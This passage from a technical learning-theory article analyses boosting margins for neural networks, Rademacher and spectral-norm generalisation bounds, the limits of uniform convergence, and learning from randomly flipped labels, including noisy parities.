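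B(½Σe_t² − ln(n + 1)) / (2Σe_t),

where ln(n + 1) replaces the slightly smaller ln n to match the theorem. This bound is lowest when every e_t equals its guaranteed minimum, γ/(2B). (For a fixed sum of edges, the sum of squares is smallest when they are all equal, and the bound then rises with the sum.) Substituting γ/(2B) leaves

γ/8 − B² ln(n + 1)/(γT).

With the stated number of rounds the second term is γ/16, so γ/16 remains.

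For B = 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the theorem requires 14,737 rounds. BoostNet adds one hidden unit per round, so the top layer has 14,737 units. The guaranteed margin is 0.00625. With a million examples, the number of rounds rises only to 22,105. The weak learner's restarts still take up almost all of the running time.

On the four corners, the theorem requires 316 rounds and guarantees a margin of 1/16. Continuing the cycle in the table for 316 rounds gives a margin of about 1.15.

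### How much of the margin boosting can recover

The lost factor of 16 is the product of four factors of two. The weak learner may return a network with only half the best edge. AdaBoost then turns that edge into a margin only about half as large. Using the bound c_t ≤ 2e_t loses nearly another factor of two, and stopping when the second term is still half of γ/8 loses the last.

Only the third of these losses is purely an artefact of the proof. For edges up to 1/2, the coefficient is at most 1.1e_t, and using this bound in the same argument gives γ/8.8 after the same number of rounds.

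AdaBoost's own loss is real. When the edge e is small, each round lowers the logarithm of the exponential average by about e²/2 and adds about e to the sum of the coefficients, so the margin tends towards e/2. Rätsch and Warmuth proved that if the largest possible margin is ρ, with coefficients that add up to 1, AdaBoost's margin in the limit is at least

−ln(1 − ρ²) / ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

This is just over ρ/2 for small ρ, for instance 0.0501 when ρ is 0.1. Rudin and colleagues proved that the bound is tight, since AdaBoost's margin can end up arbitrarily close to it.

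Taking smaller steps removes this loss. *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting* (Telgarsky, 2013) analyses AdaBoost with the coefficient νe_t, where ν is a constant between 0 and 1. Each round lowers the logarithm by at least ν(1 − ν/2)e_t² and adds only νe_t to the sum of the coefficients. The ratio of the first amount to the second is at least (1 − ν/2)e_t, which approaches the full edge e_t as ν shrinks. If every edge is at least e, the margin reaches (1 − ν)e within 2 ln(n)/(νe)² rounds. In the example with 10,000 points, keeping the same weak learner and setting ν = 1/2 guarantees a margin of 0.025 after 29,474 rounds. This margin is four times the one BoostNet guarantees, but it takes twice as many rounds.

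Rätsch and Warmuth's AdaBoost* comes within v of the largest margin in 2 log₂(n)/v² rounds. The user must choose v in advance, and Rudin and colleagues describe the algorithm as quite sensitive to that choice. They propose two self-adjusting algorithms that converge to the largest margin, although Shalev-Shwartz and Singer note that these may need on the order of 1/v³ rounds.

However, better boosting cannot make up for a poor weak learner. If every weak network has only half the best edge, these methods can guarantee at most half of γ. To guarantee 90% of γ in the example, we could take ν = 0.05 and require edges of 0.095. The weak learner would then have to come within 0.005 of the minimum loss instead of 0.05, and Theorem 2 would require about 10^19,000,000 restarts per round. The running time is still polynomial in n and d, but the constant is even more impractical.

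The other drawback is that the network's width grows with log n, however narrow the target is. This growth is unavoidable for boosting in general. Telgarsky cites a lower bound by Freund, under which a boosting method may need on the order of ln(n)/e² rounds just to classify every point correctly. BoostNet's number of rounds matches this order.

Pruning the finished network somewhat reduces the number of units needed. Grønlund, Larsen and Mathiasen (2019), in *Optimal Minimal Margin Maximization with Boosting*, first run Rätsch and Warmuth's algorithm, then discard predictors and reweight the rest so that no point's margin changes much. This comes within v of the largest margin with on the order of log(nv²)/v² predictors, instead of log(n)/v². For n = 10,000 and v = 0.05, the logarithm falls from 9.2 to 3.2. They also constructed data sets and classes of predictors for which any combination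 that comes this close to the largest margin needs at least that many predictors, up to a constant factor. This lower bound does not hold when v is very small, because n + 1 predictors are always enough to reach the largest margin. In the example that is 10,001 units, fewer than BoostNet's 14,737, but a learner would still have to find them.

These lower bounds allow arbitrary predictors, and two-layer networks with bounded weights are an easier case. As in the proof of the Maurey–Barron–Jones lemma, one can draw s of the target's hidden units at random and average their outputs with the same total weight. With Euclidean norms, a Rademacher argument in which inputs and weights swap roles shows that the expected largest error over all inputs of length at most 1 is no more than 2B²/√s. Some draw of s = 16B⁴/γ² units therefore keeps at least half the margin. In the example, this is 1,600 units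 for any n. The growth with log n thus comes from the boosting procedure, which has no access to the target's hidden units.

### Boosting whole networks and layers

BoostNet widens the top layer and leaves the depth fixed. *SelfieBoost* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) instead boosts the accuracy of a single network. The number of rounds needed to reach error ε grows like log(1/ε), assuming that stochastic gradient descent succeeds in each round. Shalev-Shwartz reports that this assumption seems to hold in practice, but making it leaves unsolved the problem that BoostNet's weak learner solves.

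*Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory* (Huang, Ash and colleagues, 2017) uses boosting to add depth. Its algorithm, BoostResNet, trains a residual network one block at a time, where each block adds its output to its input. While training a block, the algorithm places a temporary linear classifier on top. The weak predictor for that round is the difference between the scaled scores of the new classifier and the previous one. When the algorithm adds these differences, all the scores cancel except the last, so the finished network contains only one classifier.

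The guarantee depends on how much each block improves the score. Let E_t be the edge of the score before block t is added and E_(t+1) the edge afterwards. Huang and colleagues assume that

(E_(t+1)² − E_t²)/(1 − E_t²) ≥ κ²

for some fixed κ > 0. They also assume that exp(−y·(new score)) and exp(y·(old score)) do not have a positive covariance. Under these two conditions, the training error after T blocks is at most exp(−Tκ²/2).

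In BoostNet, a margin implies that a good weak network exists, and random restarts provably find one. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, do not derive their conditions from a property of the data, and their theorem assumes that each block's non-convex training problem is solved exactly. They measured a positive improvement from every block of a 50-block network on SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers, but a positive improvement can still be too small to matter. At κ = 0.001, the threshold they chose for SVHN, the two-class bound on the training error for 25 blocks is above 0.9999, which is too weak to be useful.

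In experiments, BoostResNet's main benefit was speed early in training. After 300 million gradient updates on SVHN, a 25-block network trained with BoostResNet classified 93.8% of test images correctly, against 83% for ordinary training of all blocks together. When ordinary training continued to 20 billion updates, both networks reached 96.8%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images of animals and vehicles, the network that started with BoostResNet finished at 88.1%, slightly below the 90.0% for ordinary training alone.

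## From training margin to a bound on test error

With 10,000 training examples, BoostNet may build a network with 14,737 hidden units, each with its own weight for every input. The network then has far more weights than there are examples, so a bound based on the number of weights gives no useful limit on the test error. Theorem 4(b) instead relies on the finished network's weights obeying the norm bounds of N_m and on every training point having a margin of at least γ/16. The proof uses nothing else about BoostNet, so it applies to any method that finds such a network.

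### How well N_m can fit random signs

Let s_1, …, s_n be independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. The Rademacher complexity of a class F on n inputs is

R_n(F) = E [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ s_i f(x_i) ].

The Rademacher complexity of F is 1 if functions in F with outputs of ±1 can match every pattern of signs, and 0 if F contains only one function. A class with low complexity cannot fit random labels well, so if one of its functions fits the real labels well, the fit is unlikely to be due to luck.

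For one-layer networks with Euclidean norms, the sum is the inner product of w with (1/n) Σ s_i x_i. It is largest when w has length B and points in the same direction as that vector, and its value is then B/n times the length of Σ s_i x_i. The signs are independent, so the cross terms average to zero and the expected squared length is Σ‖x_i‖², which is at most n. Hence R_n(N_1) ≤ B/√n. For inputs with ℓ_q norm at most 1, Zhang and colleagues use the bound B√(q/n), which is √2 times larger in the Euclidean case, q = 2.

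Now take an m-layer network f = Σ w_j σ(f_j). Changing the order of summation gives

(1/n) Σ_i s_i f(x_i) = Σ_j w_j · [(1/n) Σ_i s_i σ(f_j(x_i))].

The absolute values of the w_j add up to at most B, so the right-hand side is at most B times the largest bracket in absolute value. The absolute value makes no difference, because σ is odd and N_(m−1) contains −g whenever it contains g. A network with a million hidden units therefore fits the signs no better than one that puts its whole weight B on the best single unit, so the bound does not depend on the width.

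The remaining step removes σ, using a property called contraction: if φ is L-Lipschitz, applying φ to every function in F multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most L. To see why, fix every sign except s_1 and let A(f) be the sum of the other terms. Averaging over the two values of s_1 gives

½ sup over f, g in F of [φ(f(x_1)) − φ(g(x_1)) + A(f) + A(g)].

The difference of the first two terms is at most L|f(x_1) − g(x_1)|. Swapping f and g leaves A(f) + A(g) unchanged, so we can drop the absolute value. The result is the same average with L·f(x_1) in place of φ(f(x_1)). Repeating the argument for the other points removes φ entirely.

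Since σ is 1-Lipschitz, R_n(N_m) ≤ B·R_n(N_(m−1)). Each layer contributes one factor of B, and by induction

R_n(N_m) ≤ B^m √(q/n).

### The bound and the number of examples

The proof uses a ramp loss because contraction requires a Lipschitz loss, and the 0-1 loss is not Lipschitz. The ramp loss is 1 when y·f(x) ≤ 0, is 0 once y·f(x) reaches γ/16, and falls linearly in between. It is therefore Lipschitz with constant 16/γ, and it is never below the 0-1 loss. It is zero at every point in BoostNet's training set.

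Zhang and colleagues use a hinge, which keeps rising as y·f(x) becomes more negative. With B = 1 and γ = 0.1, it can reach 161, but the theorem they cite requires losses between 0 and 1. Capping the hinge at 1 turns it into the ramp and fixes the proof without changing the result.

Let G be the largest amount, over all networks in N_m, by which the expected ramp loss on a new point exceeds the average ramp loss on the training set. We bound G in three steps.

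1. Draw a second, imaginary training set of n points. The mean of G is at most the mean of the largest difference between the average losses on the two sets. Swapping the i-th points of the two sets does not change any probability, so we can attach a random sign to each pair. The mean of G is therefore at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses.
2. By contraction, this is at most 2 · (16/γ) · B^m √(q/n).
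3. Replacing one training example changes G by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality then shows that G exceeds its mean by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. The theorem that Zhang and colleagues cite has a larger term here, √(8 ln(2/δ)/n).

The training loss is zero, so with their term the result is

test error ≤ (32B^m/γ) · √(q/n) + √(8 ln(2/δ)/n).

BoostNet may fail with probability δ and the bound with probability δ, which gives the overall confidence of 1 − 2δ.

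For B = 1, q = 2, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side falls to 0.05 at about 84 million examples. BoostNet would then run for about 29,200 rounds. Almost all of the 84 million comes from the first term, where the factor of 16 lost in boosting is squared. A learner that recovered the full margin γ would need about 455,000 examples. One that used Telgarsky's smaller boosting steps, which guarantee a margin of γ/4, would need about 5.6 million.

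For the four corners of the square, where B is 3.5, m is 2 and γ is 1, the bound requires about 125 million examples. If the corners are equally likely, 16 examples include all four with probability above 95%, and when they do, any network that separates the examples makes no mistakes. The bound is much larger because it has to hold for every distribution that some network in N_m separates with margin 1.

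### From fat-shattering to spectral norms

The idea that small weights can make up for a large network goes back to Bartlett's short conference paper *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, whose full version appeared in 1998. Earlier bounds used the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. The known bounds on the VC dimension of neural networks grew at least in proportion to the number of weights. Bartlett used the fat-shattering dimension, which counts points only if the class can produce every labelling with outputs at least γ above or below some threshold at each point. The class of two-layer networks with bounded weights and any number of units can have an infinite VC dimension but a finite fat-shattering dimension.

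Bartlett's bound loosens faster than the Rademacher bound as the margin γ shrinks. For a two-layer network whose units have incoming weights with ℓ1 norm at most A, the fat-shattering dimension is of order A⁶/γ⁴, up to logarithmic factors and the scale of the inputs. The corresponding quantity in the Rademacher argument is B⁴/γ². With γ = 0.1 and A = B = 1, these quantities are 10,000 and 100.

Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, used margins to explain why boosting can keep lowering test error after training error reaches zero. They ran AdaBoost with decision trees on a letter-recognition data set. Training error was already zero after five trees, but test error fell from 8.4% at that point to 3.1% after 1,000 trees, when the combined classifier had more than two million nodes. The margins kept growing after the fifth tree, when 7.7% of the training examples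 had a margin below 0.5. After 100 trees, none did.

Schapire and colleagues' proof replaces the weighted vote with a plain average of N randomly drawn base classifiers, as in the proof of the Maurey–Barron–Jones lemma. With N of order ln(n)/θ², the average rarely differs from the full vote by more than θ/2. If the base class H is finite, there are at most |H|^N such averages, however many classifiers the original vote contains. The test error is then at most the share of training points with margin θ or less, plus a term of order √(ln(n) ln|H|/(θ²n)). They called their bounds "too loose to give practical quantitative predictions" but thought the bounds explained the shape of the error curves.

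In 2002, Koltchinskii and Panchenko, and separately Bartlett and Mendelson, used Rademacher complexity in place of such finite approximations. Zhang and colleagues apply this method to N_m.

All these bounds fix a limit on the weights before training. But when the data are separable, training with the usual logistic loss can make the weights grow without limit, along with the outputs and margins. Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018), in *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks*, showed that the complexity of a class of networks grows at least in proportion to the limit on how fast their outputs can change with the input. Without a fixed limit, a bound therefore has to divide the margin by some measure of the trained network's scale.

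Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky supplied such a measure in 2017. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, so the product of the spectral norms over the layers limits how fast the network's output can change. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) gives their bound in a simplified form:

test error ≤ share of training points with margin below γ + Õ( Π‖W_l‖ / (γ√n) ).

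The full bound also has a factor that depends on other norms of the weight matrices and can grow with width and depth. The spectral norms are those of the trained network, so the bound doesn't require a limit on them fixed in advance. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes another way to derive such a bound, which adds Gaussian noise to the weights and uses the margin to absorb the resulting change in the output.

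### The tightest margin bounds

The bound for BoostNet shrinks like 1/√n, which is slower than necessary when every training point has a large margin. For halfspaces with unit weight vectors and inputs of length at most 1, Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, settled the correct rate up to a constant. If a share p of the training points has margin γ or less, the test error is at most

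p + c · ( √(p·[ln(e/p)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n]) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ).

At p = 0 the square root disappears and the bound falls almost as fast as 1/n. Larsen and Schalburg do not compute the constant c. If c were 1, a halfspace with margin 0.1 on every training point would need about 11,600 examples for a test error of 5%, compared with the 455,000 above.

Their proof, like the analysis of Algorithm 1, starts with a random projection of the weight vector into about k dimensions. It then rounds the result to a grid of e^(ck) points, which is small enough to control the error of every grid point at once. Earlier proofs then added up the training and test points whose margin changed too much in the rounding. Larsen and Schalburg showed that the changes on the two sets largely cancel. Grønlund and colleagues proved a lower bound in 2020 that rules out further improvement for a guarantee that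 covers all halfspaces. A particular learner can still do better than the worst halfspace with the same margin. According to *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026), support vector machines, which choose the halfspace with the largest margin, have essentially optimal bounds of their own.

For weighted votes over a finite class, the same two authors proved a matching result in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025). In *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, Høgsgaard (2026) treated infinite classes with VC dimension d when every training point meets the margin. The previous best bound, from *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025), was too large by a factor of up to a squared double logarithm. Høgsgaard removed this factor by comparing the training set with a much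 smaller second sample on which the classifier gets every point wrong, and credits ChatGPT 5.5 with a significant part in finding the proof.

| Classifier | Test error when all training margins are at least θ, up to a constant | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspace | ln(eθ²n)/(θ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n | Larsen and Schalburg |
| Vote over a finite class H | ln\|H\| · ln(θ²n/ln\|H\|)/(θ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n | Larsen and Schalburg |
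| Vote over a class of VC dimension d | d · ln(θ²n/d)/(θ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n | Høgsgaard |

AdaBoost cannot avoid the logarithm in the last row, because with some weak learners it makes that many errors. Combining several runs removes the logarithm. *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (da Cunha, Larsen and Zou, 2026) analyses an algorithm that runs AdaBoost on n training examples drawn with replacement, repeats this on the order of ln(n/δ) times and takes a majority vote. Its error is of order (D + ln(1/δ))/n, where D is the size of the largest set of points on which, however they are labelled and weighted, some base classifier has an edge of at least a constant fraction of γ.

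D is at most of order d/γ², and it can be much smaller for simple base classifiers. Decision stumps, which compare one of k features with a threshold, have a VC dimension of order ln k. Ignoring constants, for 100 features and an edge of 0.01, the general bound is about 46,000, and da Cunha and colleagues' upper bound for stumps is about 9,200.

None of these voting bounds applies directly to BoostNet, whose hidden units output real numbers instead of ±1. Even if we replaced each unit of a two-layer network by its sign, the relevant VC dimension would be the number of inputs, whereas the Rademacher bound does not depend on that number. A majority vote of several BoostNet networks would also lie outside N_m, so the learner would no longer be proper.

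### Do larger margins predict lower test error?

A valid upper bound on test error can still be a poor guide to which of two classifiers is better. Breiman raised this objection in 1999, in the same work where he improved the margin bound for voting classifiers whose training points all meet the margin. That bound depends on the smallest margin, and he designed a boosting algorithm, arc-gv, to maximise that margin. Zhu and colleagues recount that arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost across the whole training set but had a higher test error. Breiman concluded that trying too hard to enlarge margins leads to overfitting.

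Later experiments reproduced the result but found that arc-gv had also used more complex base classifiers than AdaBoost. The bound depends on that complexity as well as on the margin, so it is consistent with a higher test error. Margins are therefore comparable only between classifiers built from base classifiers of equal complexity.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in neural networks. They randomly permuted 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, trained a five-layer convolutional network, and divided its margins by an estimate based on the spectral norms. When the network had 50 channels per layer and 92,610 weights, its test error began to rise after about 10 passes through the data, while its training error kept falling to zero. The smallest margins grew throughout, but the largest began to shrink at about the same time as the test error began to rise. Someone could therefore have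 used the training margins alone to decide when to stop training.

With 400 channels and about 5.8 million weights, the test error followed a similar course, but this time all the margins kept growing, so they could not be used to predict it. Zhu and colleagues argue that margins are informative only if the network is not too expressive for the data. A small network has to give up some of its large margins to fit the mislabelled points, while a large one can fit them and keep its margins. Their bound is valid for both networks, but for the larger one its complexity term is too large for changes in the margin to matter.

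The evidence from larger comparisons is also mixed. *When Quantum Meets AI* counts margin-based measures among the strongest predictors of generalisation. Yet Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), trained over 10,000 convolutional networks and found that a bound based on the product of spectral norms had a strong negative correlation with generalisation, so networks with a better bound tended to generalise worse. The margin may therefore be useful even where the norms used with it in the bounds are misleading.

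In some cases, a larger margin provably helps. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2019) studies a problem much like the four corners, where the labels depend on two coordinates in the same pattern and the other d − 2 coordinates are random signs. It compares a two-layer ReLU network, trained to the global minimum of a loss with a small penalty on the weights, with a kernel method that behaves like a very wide network whose weights barely move. The penalised network reaches the largest possible margin for its total weight and needs a number of examples proportional to d. The kernel method needs on the order of d² examples because it cannot concentrate on the two informative coordinates. In the paper's experiments, two-layer networks with wider hidden layers also had larger margins and lower test error.

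### Data on which uniform bounds fail

The bounds in this section rely on uniform convergence, meaning that they limit the gap between training and test error for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter questioned this approach in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). They trained networks on increasingly large sets of handwritten digits and found that several norm-based bounds, including the spectral-norm bound, grew with the number of examples while the test error fell. They then constructed problems in which every uniform convergence bound fails.

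A simplified version of their linear example has 1,000 training points. The first coordinate of each input is a weak signal, the label times a small number a. The other million coordinates are Gaussian noise, which together form a vector of length about 63a. The vector w is the average of y_i x_i over the training set, which is also the direction of the first gradient step from zero. In units of a², the value of y·⟨w, x⟩ is as follows.

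- On a training point it is about 5. The signal contributes 1, and the noise contributes 4 because w contains a copy of that point's own noise.
- On a new point it is about 1, give or take 0.13, so w almost never makes a mistake.
- On a training point with its noise reversed, it is about 1 − 4 = −3, so w is wrong.

Reversing the noise in every training point gives a data set exactly as probable as the original. On that set, w misclassifies all 1,000 points, although its test error is almost zero. Even if the class contains only the functions that training produces on typical data, it includes w, so the largest gap between training and test error is close to 1.

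This gap is harmless because the test error is below the training error, and margin bounds limit only how far the test error can rise above it. But those bounds are also of little use on the same data. A halfspace that uses only the noise part of w has 89% of the margin of w on the training set, yet does no better than chance on new points. In *Max-margin works while large margin fails* (2022), Glasgow, Wei and colleagues studied Nagarajan and Kolter's linear setting. They proved that, with a strong enough signal, every classifier close to the largest margin has almost no test error, while one with half the largest margin can have a high test error.

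The example does not contradict Theorem 4(b), because with inputs of length 1, the margin of w is only about 0.035, and the bound is far above 1 with 1,000 examples. In general, a halfspace can fit n points of pure noise with a margin of at most about 1/√n, so a fixed margin rules out this kind of fit once n is large enough.

BoostNet, however, guarantees a margin of only γ/16. Suppose the signal is strong enough for a margin of γ = 0.1 and noise makes up the rest of each input. A halfspace that ignores the signal can reach this guaranteed margin, 0.00625, on about 25,000 training points. With B = 1, any proof that uses only BoostNet's guaranteed margin therefore needs more than 25,000 examples, while the bound above requires 84 million.

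## Why labels flipped less than half the time remain informative

The margin bounds in the previous section assume that every training label is correct. If noise has flipped 10% of the labels, a classifier that fits all of them is wrong on about 10% of the training points. The labels are still useful, because random flips change the error of every classifier in the same predictable way.

### Two identities

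Let y* be the true label of x and y the label that the learner receives. Noise flips the label with probability η, so

E[y | x] = (1 − η)y* + η(−y*) = (1 − 2η)y*.

If each ±1 label is flipped with probability η, the noisy label equals the true label times 1 − 2η on average. At η = 0.3, the noisy labels of a positive point average 0.4.

Now take a classifier with clean error c. It disagrees with the received label if it is wrong and the label is intact, or if it is right and noise has flipped the label. Therefore

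noisy error = c(1 − η) + (1 − c)η = η + (1 − 2η)c.

When the flip probability η is below one half, a classifier's expected error on noisy labels rises with its error c on clean labels, so the classifier with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest clean error. This holds even if no classifier in the class is perfect. It applies when error is the fraction of mistakes, but can fail for a surrogate loss such as the exponential loss in AdaBoost.

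At η = 1/2, every classifier has a noisy error of 1/2, and the data have the same distribution whatever the true labels are. When η is above one half, the classifier with the lowest noisy error has the highest clean error. Labels y* with a flip rate of 0.7 produce exactly the same data as labels −y* with a flip rate of 0.3. Since N_m contains −f whenever it contains f, a learner would return the negation of the right network and could not detect the mistake. If η is known to be above one half, the learner can reverse every label first.

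Both identities require the same flip rate at every input. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, a and b, which are both truly positive. Input a has probability 0.1 and flip rate 0.6, while input b has probability 0.9 and flip rate 0.48. The average flip rate is 0.492, but the true rule has a higher noisy error (0.492) than the rule that labels input a negative and input b positive (0.472).

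A flip rate that changes over time does less harm. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, lets an adversary choose a separate flip rate for each successive example, which allows for bursts of errors. The adversary must fix the rates before seeing any inputs and keep their running average at or below η. Shuffling the examples then makes them look almost like examples with a constant flip rate, so any class that is efficiently learnable with a constant rate is also efficiently learnable with these changing rates.

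### How many noisy examples are enough

The customs officer from the first section had N candidate rules, one of them perfect, and adopted any rule that agreed with the result of every search. Suppose some searches give the wrong result, because an inspector overlooks a stash or someone hides contraband in an innocent traveller's luggage. Even the perfect rule will disagree with these results, so Angluin and Laird choose the rule with the fewest disagreements.

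The perfect rule has noisy error η. A rule with clean error above ε has noisy error above η + s, where s = ε(1 − 2η). For such a bad rule to win, either the perfect rule's observed disagreement rate must be at least η + s/2, or the bad rule's must be at most η + s/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, each of these events has probability at most exp(−ns²/2) after n examples. Adding up the probabilities over all N rules gives a total below δ if

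n = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

Angluin and Laird mention that Laird improved the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε. One way to see why this is possible is to compare a bad rule with the perfect rule directly. They differ on a fraction c of the inputs, where c is the bad rule's clean error, and all other examples count equally for or against both. The bad rule can tie or win only if noise has flipped at least half of the labels on which they differ. For j such labels, Chernoff's bound puts the probability of this at no more than (1 − (1 − 2η)²)^(j/2). Averaging over j gives at most exp(−nc(1 − 2η)²/2), so

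n = 2 ln(N/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η)²)

examples are enough.

The table uses the officer's values: 1,000 rules, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02.

| Flip rate η | Noisy error of the perfect rule | Noisy error at clean error 0.2 | Examples, 1/ε² bound | Examples, 1/ε bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.260 | 900 | 170 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.380 | 3,598 | 677 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.440 | 14,392 | 2,705 |
| 0.49 | 0.490 | 0.494 | 1,439,116 | 270,495 |

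Without flipped labels, 55 searches were enough. The officer needs about three times as many at a flip rate of 10%, and about 5,000 times as many at 49%.

No method can avoid the factor 1/(1 − 2η)². When η is near one half, a noisy label carries at most about 0.72(1 − 2η)² bits of information about the true one, which is 0.00029 bits at η = 0.49. Identifying one rule among 1,000 takes about 10 bits. So at this flip rate the officer needs more than 30,000 searches, if no two rules are similar enough to substitute for each other.

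*Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* generalises Laird's result to infinite classes. The VC dimension D replaces the logarithm of N, and the bound is of order D/(ε(1 − 2η)²), up to logarithmic factors.

The power of 1 − 2η in such sample-size bounds depends on which error ε refers to. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) defines ε as the amount by which the error on noisy labels exceeds η. This excess is 1 − 2η times the error on clean labels, so a sample size proportional to 1/((1 − 2η)ε) under that definition is proportional to 1/((1 − 2η)²ε) when ε is the error on clean labels.

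### When the flip rate is unknown

The officer can find the rule with the fewest disagreements without knowing the flip rate η. The flip rate matters only for deciding how many examples to collect, and an upper bound below one half is enough for that.

Angluin and Laird find an upper bound on η by trying the guesses 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, halving the distance to one half each time. In each round they draw a new sample and compute the lowest rate at which any rule disagrees with its labels, which should be close to η. They stop once this rate is below the current guess by more than a safety gap, which is 1/8 in the first round and halves in each later one. The samples are large enough that the lowest rate is unlikely to fall short of η by more than the gap, so the guess they stop at is very probably at least η.

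At η = 0.3, the procedure almost certainly continues past the first round, because it stops there only if the smallest rate is below 0.125. In the second round the threshold is 0.3125, and the procedure may or may not stop. In the third round the threshold is about 0.41, and the procedure very probably stops, with a bound of 7/16. In general, the value of 1 − 2η computed from the bound is more than a quarter of the true value, so using the bound in the formulas above multiplies the sample size by less than 16.

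### When counting disagreements takes too long

These bounds cover the number of examples needed but not the time it takes to find the best rule. Angluin and Laird show that this search can be intractable even for conjunctions, simple rules that label an input positive if every variable in some chosen set equals 1. With clean labels, a learner can find a conjunction that fits the examples by keeping every variable that equals 1 in all the positive ones. But finding the conjunction with the fewest disagreements on an arbitrary list of labelled examples is NP-complete.

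The proof starts from vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Each point becomes a variable, and also a positive example in which only that variable is 0. Each link becomes a negative example in which only the variables for its two ends are 0, repeated so many times that a conjunction with the fewest possible mistakes must classify it correctly. Such a conjunction must include at least one end of every link, and each variable it includes causes one mistake. The fewest possible mistakes therefore equal the size of the smallest cover.

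Angluin and Laird avoid this problem by testing the variables one at a time. If a variable belongs to the true conjunction, every example in which it is 0 is truly negative, so a fraction η of those examples carry positive labels. Otherwise the fraction is η + (1 − 2η)p, where p is the share of those examples that are truly positive. A learner can discard the variables for which this fraction is clearly above η and those that are almost never 0. The resulting conjunction may not have the fewest disagreements with the sample, but it has low clean error, and the method runs in polynomial time. They prove this for a larger class, in which each condition can be an "or" of up to k variables or their negations.

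### Noisy parities

No such shortcut is known for parity functions. An input consists of d bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones among a secret subset of them is odd or even. Each clean example gives a linear equation modulo 2 in d unknowns, one for each bit, which indicate whether the bit belongs to the subset. Once there are d independent equations, Gaussian elimination finds the subset in about d³ steps.

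A small number of noisy examples also determines the subset. If the inputs are uniformly random, any two parities differ on exactly half of them, so every wrong parity has clean error 1/2. For d = 50, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, the 1/ε argument above requires only 242 examples, but there are 2^50 (about 10^15) parities to compare.

Elimination fails because adding equations also combines their noise. With labels written as ±1, adding j equations multiplies their labels. By the identity for the average label, the mean of this product is (1 − 2η)^j times its true value. At η = 0.1, the label of a sum of 25 equations is wrong with probability 0.498.

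Another approach is to draw d independent equations, hope that noise has flipped none of their labels, solve them, and check the answer on other examples. For 50 bits and η = 0.1, this works about once in 200 attempts, so a problem of this size is easy. For 1,000 bits, it would take about 6 × 10^45 attempts. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a faster algorithm that takes about 2^(d/log d) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent, which is still far from polynomial.

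Researchers in cryptography and learning theory have assumed since the early 1990s that learning parity with noise is hard, according to *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026). The evidence for this assumption is weaker than for the hardness of learning with errors, a related problem that uses a larger modulus and small numerical errors. If learning with errors were easy on average, certain lattice problems would be easy even in the worst case. For noisy parities, *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) describes only one argument of this kind, due to Brakerski and colleagues. It assumes that decoding a linear code with a low error rate is hard in the worst case, and it shows hardness only for parities whose flip rate is very close to one half. Covering a constant flip rate requires the stronger assumption that decoding is hard even for algorithms that take 2^O(√d)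 steps.

Two results from late 2026 concern related problems, but neither provides a polynomial-time algorithm for noisy parities. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm that counts the solutions of logical formulas in subexponential time, which is still slower than polynomial time. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. In November, Anthropic presented a quantum attack on some structured versions of learning with errors. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice cryptosystem.

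### Why parities do not contradict the network guarantee

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for flipped labels is consistent with the difficulty of learning noisy parities. A neural network can compute a parity, but parities over many bits have a very small margin.

Write the bits as ±1 and divide them by √d, so that inputs have length 1. Suppose a network in N_m separates a parity of k of the d bits with margin γ on all inputs. Reversing any one of these k bits reverses the label, so the network's output must change by at least 2γ. As with Blum and Rivest's hard examples, the bounds on the weights limit how much one input can change the output, here to an average of at most 2B^m/√(kd) over the k bits. Hence

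γ ≤ B^m / √(kd).

For a parity of all d bits, the margin γ is at most B^m/d. With 1,000 bits, two layers and B = 3.5, this bound is about 0.012. The guarantee is polynomial only when m, B and γ are constant. It does not cover these parities, because the margin shrinks as d grows if m and B are fixed, and keeping the margin constant would require B to grow with d.

A small margin does not by itself make a problem hard. When k = 1, the label is a single bit and easy to learn, but the margin is at most B^m/√d.

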